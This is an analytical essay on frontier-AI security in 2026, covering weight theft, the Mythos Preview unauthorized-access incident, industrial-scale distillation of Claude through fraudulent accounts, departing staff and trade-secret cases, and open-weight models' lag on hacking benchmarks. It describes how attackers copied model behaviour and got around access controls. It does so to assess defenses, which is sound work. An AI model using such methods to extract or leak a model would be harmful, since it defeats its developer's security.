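In 2026, security goals advanced further than the protections companies claimed to have. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's revised policy keeps ASL-3 protections for its models but recommends that the industry reach SL4. Researchers have also published a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and Sella Nevo, who worked on the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The publication of a standard is not evidence that any company meets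 it.

In October 2026, researchers at a firm called Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software. They reached meeting notes, details of job offers and Slack messages, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said that it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the researchers did not reach weights or source code. If so, the company guards its weights much better than its office systems, as RAND would advise. But information about employees' pay and candidates' job offers could still help a spy decide whom to approach.

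On November 30, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve safety and security. Amodei said he might wait longer if he was not satisfied with the progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). On the available evidence, a leading company can probably keep its weights from a terrorist group or a criminal gang, but it has no good grounds for promising to keep them from a state that makes the theft a priority.

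### Is a closed model "security by obscurity"?

Security professionals use "security by obscurity" to mean the mistake of relying on attackers not to know how a system works. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) trace the objection to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key has to stay secret, and the owner can replace a key. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but they object to depending on it, because a flaw exists whether or not anyone has found it, and secrecy keeps away the people who would have reported it.

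A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can revoke a stolen password. Changing a password makes the stolen copy worthless, but a stolen model works as well as before even if the developer trains a better one.

Weights are also harder to store safely than passwords. A website can check a password while keeping only a scrambled version of it. A developer can encrypt weights on a disk, with a replaceable key, but the chips ordinarily have to work with the decrypted numbers. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step for protecting weights, though it was not ready for large-scale use in mid-2024.

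Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an army should assume that the enemy has its cipher machine, but it still keeps its messages secret. The weights of a dangerous model correspond to those messages. A developer who keeps the weights secret to stop people from using them is therefore not making the mistake Kerckhoffs warned about, and to that extent the comparison with security by obscurity fails.

The comparison does apply to the defenses around the weights, which should hold even if an attacker has the floor plan, the list of software and the names of the guards. The comparison also applies to a model's safeguards. A filter that works only until somebody discovers the right phrasing is weak from the start. Independent researchers with access to the model might find the weakness before criminals do.

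Still, the lessons of open software apply only partly to open models. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix bugs promptly. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way programmers read code. And a developer can fix a flaw in a closed model for every user, while people who have downloaded a model can keep the flawed version, including those who want the flaw.

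### LLaMA and Mythos Preview

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. RAND notes that at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly, citing this leak and a later one of a model from the French company Mistral.

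Meta had already sent copies of LLaMA's weights to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into its data centers to leak them. One careless recipient was enough. Legal demands to remove the files could do little. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, considers a model's size important to whether such demands work, because people tend to run large models in commercial data centers. But enthusiasts could run the smaller versions of LLaMA at home. The case is strong evidence against sharing a dangerous model's weights with a selected group and expecting them to stay there, though it shows little about how well a company can guard weights that it keeps to itself.

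Anthropic did not share the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, but in April 2026 it let about 40 companies use the model to strengthen their security before any wider release. On April 21, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had also been using the model since the day Anthropic announced the program. The forum users supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

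*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the group combined the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, with a guess about where the model was located online. The guess drew on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The objection to relying on obscurity applies here, because an address that follows a pattern is not protected from people who know the pattern. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no indication that the activity went further.

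The damage seems to have been small. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks. There is no sign that anyone obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. But the group had been using one of the most closely restricted models for two weeks when Bloomberg reported the breach.

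David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk does rise quickly with the number of people who have access. If each of n people independently has a probability p of letting an outsider in, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, the risk is about 3% for 30 people and about 86% for 2,000.

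Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but this is a guess. Spies could presumably have exploited the same weakness that hobbyists could, but no published account shows that any did.

### Copying through the interface

Distillation copies a model's behavior without a break-in or a leak. The copier sends the stronger model many questions, x₁ to x_N, and records its answers, y₁ to y_N. The copier then trains a weaker model to reduce the error L = −(1/N) Σ log q(yᵢ | xᵢ), where q is the probability that the weaker model gives to the stronger model's answer. As L falls, the weaker model becomes more likely to give the same answers. Its weights differ from the stronger model's, but it behaves similarly, at least on the kinds of questions the copier asked.

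Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. In 2024, RAND listed distillation among the ways to copy a model, and most of its experts agreed that nobody knew how well such AI-specific attacks would work.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning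 behind a finished answer, which gives a weaker model steps to imitate. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers to help reward its own model for good ones during training.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly bought access from resellers that ran networks of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it. The reported totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which helps explain why a limit on each account's use, such as the one in RAND's SL3, would not stop a campaign like this.

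Anthropic gives fairly specific evidence. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and found that MiniMax's activity fit the company's product plans. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic also says other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations.

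However, outsiders cannot check most of this. The post describes the grounds for attribution but does not include the underlying records, and Anthropic shared its technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. The resellers also mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests, so it is hard to know how many of the 16 million exchanges were used to train a model. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it wants export controls and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them.

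The campaigns probably took place. Anthropic's broader claim, that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, has much less support. Testing it would require comparing a model trained on Claude's answers with an otherwise identical one trained without them, and the post contains no such comparison. Anthropic described further cases in its September report on misuse, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*.

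For the security argument, the fact that these three laboratories could buy the answers at all matters more than how much they gained. Each answer is a small sample of what the model can do, so a company that sells millions of answers a day has disclosed part of the model, even if nobody obtains the weights. A copier can learn only from answers the model gives, however, so a model that reliably refuses to explain how to make a virus provides no examples of such explanations. But general programming skill is also useful for breaking into computers, and Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards.

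A developer can make distillation harder by checking identities, hiding the model's reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns across accounts. But it cannot prevent distillation entirely while it has customers, because a copier's requests may look the same as anyone else's.

Keeping the model entirely in-house closes this route, since outsiders who cannot ask it questions have no answers to train on. Restricting it to selected partners closes the route only in part. Since distillation can work with few examples, two weeks of unnoticed access to Mythos Preview could in principle have been enough to copy some narrow skill, though nobody has reported that the group tried. Anthropic's September figures are consistent with this, since the company says all the cases of misuse in that report, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which anyone could buy.

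Full withholding can also make the weights easier to guard. RAND did not think the products and practices available in 2024 could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. A model with no customers does not have to be online, so its developer could run it on an isolated network, with fewer machines and fewer users, which is much closer to what SL5 requires. The developer's own staff would then have to work inside that network and could not connect the model to the internet, which would make it much less useful. If a company withholds a model from the public but lets thousands of employees use it on ordinary connected systems, it prevents outsiders from distilling the model but does little to protect the weights from spies.

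## Keeping the methods: what departing staff take with them

A developer can stop its researchers from copying a model's weights but not from knowing its training methods, because people have to understand a method to apply it, find its faults and improve it. Many methods can also be described in a sentence. In 2022 the London laboratory DeepMind reported that developers had been making their language models too large and training them on too little text. Its model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the earlier Gopher, with 280 billion, though both took about the same computing power to train. If DeepMind had kept the result secret, one engineer could still have revealed it in conversation, and a rival that heard only this finding would have known what to change in its next model.

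Researchers who change employers will go on using what they know, sometimes without remembering where they learned it. No court can make them forget it, though a company that finds its files on a former employee's laptop can ask a court to order him to delete them.

### Documents, ideas and tacit knowledge

Documents such as source code, chip designs and records of experiments are the easiest part of a method to guard, because anyone who copies them may leave traces in the company's logs. A researcher can remember an idea like the Chinchilla result without copying anything, so taking it to a new employer leaves no such trace. Researchers also remember what failed, and one who tells a new employer that a promising technique did not work can save it weeks of computing time without describing anything that did.

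Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. An experienced engineer can tell which odd signals in a training run are harmless and which mean the run is about to fail, but may not be able to write down how. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser whose design was already in print. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he reported that none had succeeded from written sources alone, and that the successful teams had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

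By that measure, a hired engineer can be more useful than a stolen manual. But the comparison with AI is loose, because much of what an AI engineer knows ends up in code, which does the same thing on any sufficiently similar machines. A copied code base therefore probably helps a rival more than an article about lasers helped a physicist. One engineer rarely knows all of a large training run, however, so a rival may need to hire several people from the same team.

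### What the law protects

In the United States, a company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 if somebody improperly acquires, discloses or uses its trade secrets. Information qualifies if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. An idea that an engineer has memorized can qualify too. Proving a violation is difficult because the company has to say exactly what the secret was and show that someone misused it, which is much easier with a downloaded file than with a remark in a meeting. A rival that works out the same method independently does not violate the act. Courts also generally treat an engineer's general skill and experience as her own, so the law does not cover most tacit knowledge.

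The act also limits what a judge can do before a secret is disclosed. The judge can forbid someone to disclose it, but cannot keep her out of a job merely because of what she knows.

A non-compete clause avoids the problem of proof. The employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving, so the employer only has to show where she works now. But California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. Since 2024 its law has also covered clauses signed in other states. Developers worried about secrets may overlook the ban's benefits. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that it helped Silicon Valley outgrow the technology district around Boston, because employees took ideas with them when they changed companies.

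English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is no wider than reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind had used such clauses to make some British staff wait before joining a competitor. Six months was common for people working on Gemini models, and some senior researchers had to wait a year. Some staff were paid throughout while doing no work.

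Researchers who are paid to wait a year before joining a rival will still remember their old employer's methods, but those methods may be out of date by then. For a secret that will be worth little in a year, the wait can therefore protect almost as well as permanent silence. It is expensive for the company and frustrating for researchers, who miss a year of a fast-moving field. It also protects only methods known solely to staff in Britain. If colleagues in California know the same method, any of them can resign and start at a rival the next week.

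### Two court cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, was prosecuted for copying company documents. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's own AI chips, the hardware that connects them and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training models. During those months he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding one himself. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

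In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Only the espionage charges require a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The legal news service MLex reports that Chhabria thought the evidence suggested only an intent to "make money off the Chinese government". He upheld the theft convictions, though Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized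 and feeble".

On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Each theft count had carried up to ten years. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the State Department sanctioned his business network of five Chinese entities (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

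Prosecutors first charged Ding 22 months after he began copying the files, and the sanctions came almost three years after he had downloaded them to his own computer. A rival with those files could have used them for all that time, though it is doubtful that any did. Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyer told the jury "he never used them, he never transferred them", and the court's findings do not describe a working copy of Google's system. We can learn little from the case about skilled spies, who would presumably be harder to catch, but it does show that an engineer with ordinary access could copy design documents for most of a year at one of the world's richest technology companies.

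The second dispute began over allegedly copied files and led to a court order limiting what an engineer could discuss. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had helped develop its chatbot Grok. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that Li sold about $7 million in company stock, quit three days later and then admitted in writing that he had taken secrets and tried to cover his tracks. Li has denied wrongdoing. Five days after xAI filed the complaint, Judge Rita Lin barred him from discussing generative AI with anyone at OpenAI, which had offered him a job. Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reports that the order was to last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in his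 possession had been deleted. A court can apparently act within days if a company has evidence of copied files. OpenAI says that Li never came to work there. The suit was still pending in June 2026.

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of poaching xAI staff and encouraging them to steal. Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She wrote that it pointed to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time" rather than to misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI tried again with a complaint about a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and wanted to learn what Li knew about it.

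On June 15 Lin dismissed this version too, and barred xAI from bringing it again. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports her reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about their past work, and that nobody could infer from such a question that OpenAI had pushed Li to leak anything. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* repeats an argument that Tishler, a trade secrets lawyer, made in February. She said that if xAI could prove a theft, the case would turn on "what did OpenAI know, and when did it know it?" Few companies could answer that question about a conversation in a rival's office.

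The ruling means that xAI had not alleged enough facts to go to trial. It leaves open whether OpenAI learned anything from the eight people it hired. A rival can ask a candidate what she worked on, hire her and give her similar work, and her former employer will have a weak case unless it can point to a file or an incriminating message.

### How often people move

Researchers change companies often enough to make this a practical problem. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people leave at a constant rate, about 11% leave Anthropic each year and 18% leave OpenAI. These figures cover all employees and all destinations, including universities and retirement, so the rate at which researchers leave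 for direct competitors must be lower.

Sometimes, however, a company hires several people from the same rival. In a June 2025 memo that CNBC published, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, named eleven people he had hired for a new superintelligence laboratory, seven of them from OpenAI. Because those seven joined at about the same time, together they could bring parts of a method that none of them knew completely.

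Former staff have also founded many of the companies that now compete with their old employers. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab soon afterwards. A researcher from DeepMind and two from Meta who had worked on LLaMA founded the French company Mistral in 2023. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, count the origins of Thinking Machines Lab, xAI and Mistral among the developments that shaped today's AI industry. Few of these founders needed to steal anything, because investors were paying for people who already knew how to build a frontier model.

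Nobody has measured how long an AI method stays inside the company that discovered it, but the economist Edwin Mansfield measured this for other industries. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), he surveyed 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year of its development. Processes took somewhat longer to leak than products, which a competitor can buy and take apart. Information spread through people who changed jobs, and also through suppliers, customers, patent applications and informal talk among engineers.

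A training method resembles the processes in Mansfield's survey, since customers see only the finished model. That would suggest it takes somewhat more than a year to leak. But a chemical company may need a new factory to use a rival's process, while an AI laboratory can test a rival's idea on chips it already owns. The survey also relied on firms' own estimates of what their competitors knew, and a competitor that knows how a process works still has to get it working. So a year is a reasonable starting guess for how long an AI method stays secret, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

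### Fewer people in the secret

A company that cannot stop people from leaving can still reduce the number who know each secret. Suppose, for example, that 50 people know a method and each has a 5% chance per year of leaving for a rival. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one leaves within t years is 1 − 0.95^(50t). Over six months, that is 1 − 0.95^25, or about 72%. If only five people know the method, the chance over six months is 1 − 0.95^2.5, or about 12%. The first departure becomes more likely than not after a little over three months with 50 people, and after about two years and eight months with five.

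The example assumes that everyone who leaves passes the method on. If only one in five of those who leave does so in a form the rival can use, the effective rate is 1% per person a year, and the chance of a leak within six months falls to about 22% for 50 people and 2.5% for five. People also leave in groups, as the eight did at xAI. At the same average rate, group departures make it less likely that anyone leaves in a given six months, but a group that does leave takes more knowledge with it.

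If all 50 people had to wait six months before joining a competitor, nobody who left after the discovery could start at a rival in the first six months, and the 72% would apply to the following six months instead. If people comply, a waiting period can therefore protect a short-lived secret known to a large team better than secrecy within the company protects one known to a small team.

Developers limit which of their own staff know their methods. Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that Anthropic shares its most valuable efficiency improvements only with the staff who need to know them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a similar practice, known as "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also "in the tent" before discussing it in a shared office.

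Such compartments slow research down. An engineer outside the group may spend weeks on a problem that someone inside has already solved, and the group cannot get help from a colleague who doesn't know the problem exists. The physicist Richard Feynman described an extreme case in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 lecture about his work on the atomic bomb. He supervised young soldiers who ran calculating machines, and the army had not told them what the work was for. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them they were helping to build a bomb, they solved nine in three months. The soldiers had also found better ways to organize the calculations, but Feynman, speaking thirty years later, thought they had looked for them because they finally understood the task.

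Compartments also reduce the number of people who can notice a mistake. In the same lecture Feynman recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium in ways that could have caused a nuclear accident. Secrecy had kept the people at Los Alamos from explaining to them that uranium dissolved in water can start a chain reaction in smaller amounts than dry uranium. An AI company faces a similar risk if the staff who test a model for dangerous behavior don't know how their colleagues trained it.

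### What the methods are worth

Whether these costs are worth paying depends on how much better a model becomes through its developer's secrets. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the computing power that went into training it. They then estimated how much of the difference between models came from computing power and how much from other sources. Their equation is:

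ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and c is the computing power used for training. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The term ν depends only on the developer and captures the "secret sauce", whatever makes one company's models score higher than others trained at the same time with the same computing power. The last term, ε, is the part of the individual model's score that the other terms don't explain.

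The left side of the equation is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The estimated value of β is 0.79, which means that ten times the computing power multiplies those odds by about 2.2. That would be expected to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The researchers also converted the other terms into computing power. An advantage of ν has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 10^(ν/β). Shared progress over the period had an estimated effect of 0.69, so a developer in 2023 would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much computing power to match the score of an otherwise similar model from late 2024.

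The researchers attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models to computing power. The top model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The top model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 84.6% and used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power. The researchers estimate that the extra computing power alone would have raised the score by even more. OpenAI's advantage over Meta added only about as much to the score as doubling the computing power would have.

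The developer made much more difference for smaller models. Small developers needed about 60 times as much computing power to match the results of some companies. Among the major developers, the computing power needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and company-specific advantages and shared progress contributed about equally to that drop.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead for long without superior access to computing power. If so, guarding its methods does fairly little to keep a developer ahead of a rival with plenty of chips. A rival that is short of chips has more to gain from learning those methods. Suppose a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power learns a method that makes training ten times as efficient. It can then match the leader, even if nearly all the differences among existing models come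 from computing power. American limits on chip exports to China therefore make American methods more valuable to Chinese laboratories.

The results for smaller models matter more for terrorists and criminals. These groups could not use a training method themselves, but they could run a small model that someone else had trained with it and published. Dangerous abilities tend to appear first in large, expensive models, and better methods later make them available in models that run on an ordinary computer. A leaked method could shorten that delay. The researchers note that cheaper models also lower costs for malicious users, though not necessarily the cost of access to the most advanced technology. So the secrets most worth keeping from weak attackers may be the ones that make a modest model cheap, even if they don't improve the best models.

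This conclusion goes further than the data firmly support. The term ν covers everything a company does consistently better than others, including its choice of data and its use of larger models to teach smaller ones, and a rival could not copy all of that from a departing engineer. For example, Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the efficient small model in the comparison at 15%, by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left. The computing power that the study assigns to Minitron is about what the retraining took, so it appears to leave out the much larger amount used to train the original model. A developer could not have built Minitron from nothing with so little computing power, but might have done so by starting from somebody else's open-weight model.

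The estimates are weakest for the companies that keep the most secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not publish how much computing power they use, so the researchers relied on outside estimates, and the data include few of these companies' models. Their measured advantages over small developers are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The main results still held when the researchers removed the models with estimated figures.

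The study may also attribute some of the effect of secret methods to computing power. A company can spend 5,000 times as much on a training run only if it knows how to keep thousands of chips working together and how to predict whether the run will succeed. OpenAI's forecasting technique for GPT-4 was one such method, as was much of the technology in the files Ding copied. In the equation, this knowledge increases c but not ν.

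Finally, the data end in March 2025. The researchers left out ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they could not count the computing power these models use while reasoning. When they included those models as a check, computing power remained the largest factor at the frontier but explained less of the progress. Reasoning models have since become standard at the leading companies. Much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning, and xAI accused OpenAI of seeking its secrets in that area. Methods may therefore matter more at today's frontier than the 80 to 90% figure suggests, but no comparable study covers the models of 2026.

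## How long a withheld capability stays exclusive

Theft, distillation and departing staff can each end a developer's advantage. So can a rival that does the same research by itself, and no lock or contract prevents that. Withholding can therefore only buy time. Lead time is the time from when one developer first has a capability until a given adversary has an equal one. If the developer first has it on date T₀ and adversary A has its equal on date T_A, the lead over A is:

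L_A = T_A − T₀

How long a developer's lead lasts depends on the adversary. If a spy agency copies the weights in the first week, the lead over its government lasts no more than a week. The lead over a rival company lasts until that company trains a comparable model of its own. A criminal gang cannot train one, so it has to wait until somebody publishes weights that are as good. A gang without access to a data center has to wait until such a model can run on an ordinary computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a summary of the research organization's measurements, estimates that the wait for a model that runs on an ordinary computer is a year or less for general ability.

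A rival model counts as equal only if it matches the withheld model's dangerous capability. For example, a rival that writes better essays but cannot find software flaws does not end a lead in hacking.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model of roughly the same quality, in July 2024. OpenAI's lead over people who depend on published weights was about 16 months counted from GPT-4's release, or 23 months counted from the end of its training.

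If a developer never puts a model on general sale, outsiders may know only when it was announced. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model had strong exploit-building ability five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's true lead was longer, because it had tested Mythos Preview before announcing it.

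Most measurements count from release, because that date is public. They give the open-weight lag, the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best released closed model on a given test. If the developer used its model internally for h months before releasing it, the lead over someone who needs published weights is:

L = lag + h

So this person waits h months longer than the lag. The lead over a rival laboratory is lag + h − r, where r is the number of months the rival had its own model before publishing the weights. The lead equals the lag if both companies hold their models back equally long, and is shorter if the rival holds its models back longer.

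### How far behind open-weight models are

On June 16, 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Several groups then estimated how far it lagged behind closed models by looking for the earlier closed model that it matched. Their estimates ranged from three months to almost seven.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in two ways. In the first test, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a data analyst to ones suited to a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would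 take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall there because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

AISI used these results to estimate a lag of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. The evidence that the lag has narrowed is limited, because AISI tested only two open-weight models for the newer estimate. The second, DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed by five months on the short tasks. In the simulated network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for hacking even at its release. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore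 longer than seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) instead estimated each model's ability from which tasks it solved and how hard they were. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking and, in overall ability, GPT-5.2 from December 2025. A third analysis, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), used a commercial index of hard benchmarks and matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4 from March 2026.

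| What was compared | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial index (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Hacking benchmarks (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Attack on a simulated network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

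Every row has the same model and release date, so the differences come from the tests. Easy tests can hide a gap between two models when both score near the top of the scale. CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview on graduate-level science questions, but 21.4% and 57.2% on a test of building attacks against the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model that its developer has tuned to them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. But CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote. Clark suspects in *Import AI 465* that open-weight models generalize less well than their scores suggest. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI's result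 is consistent with his suspicion.

The measured lag also depends on what counts as a match. Epoch AI measured general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted a match if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of them. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months for the same models when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher.

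Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so its estimate of the lag in general ability has grown by one month, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has shrunk. It would be rash to extrapolate from either trend. The two estimates cover different abilities and periods, and Epoch AI's one-month change is smaller than the effect of its matching rule.

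For hacking alone, the estimates from 2026 agree fairly well. Lyptus Research measures the longest tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a human. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found the best open-weight models about 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus also found that the length of these tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best open-weight models could therefore handle attacks about half as long as the best closed models could. If the lag and the doubling time stay constant, the difference in task length will also double every 5.7 months.

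In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry and Jaeho Lee for Epoch AI, estimated that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. AISI had warned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) had partly answered that question. It reports that Moonshot's model matched the Anthropic model, introduced in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but did not publish the weights until November, so the lag was about four months for Moonshot's customers and five for people who needed the weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

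People who rely on published weights would therefore lack a withheld model's new hacking abilities for about four to seven months, plus any time the developer had the model before the lag is counted. Nobody has comparable measurements for biological weapons, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other abilities.

Epoch AI gives another reason that such figures may understate the true gap. The leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety or competitive reasons, and the index excludes models without enough public test results. If one of these models reached a given level before any released model did, the lag should start at the earlier date.

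### Independent discovery

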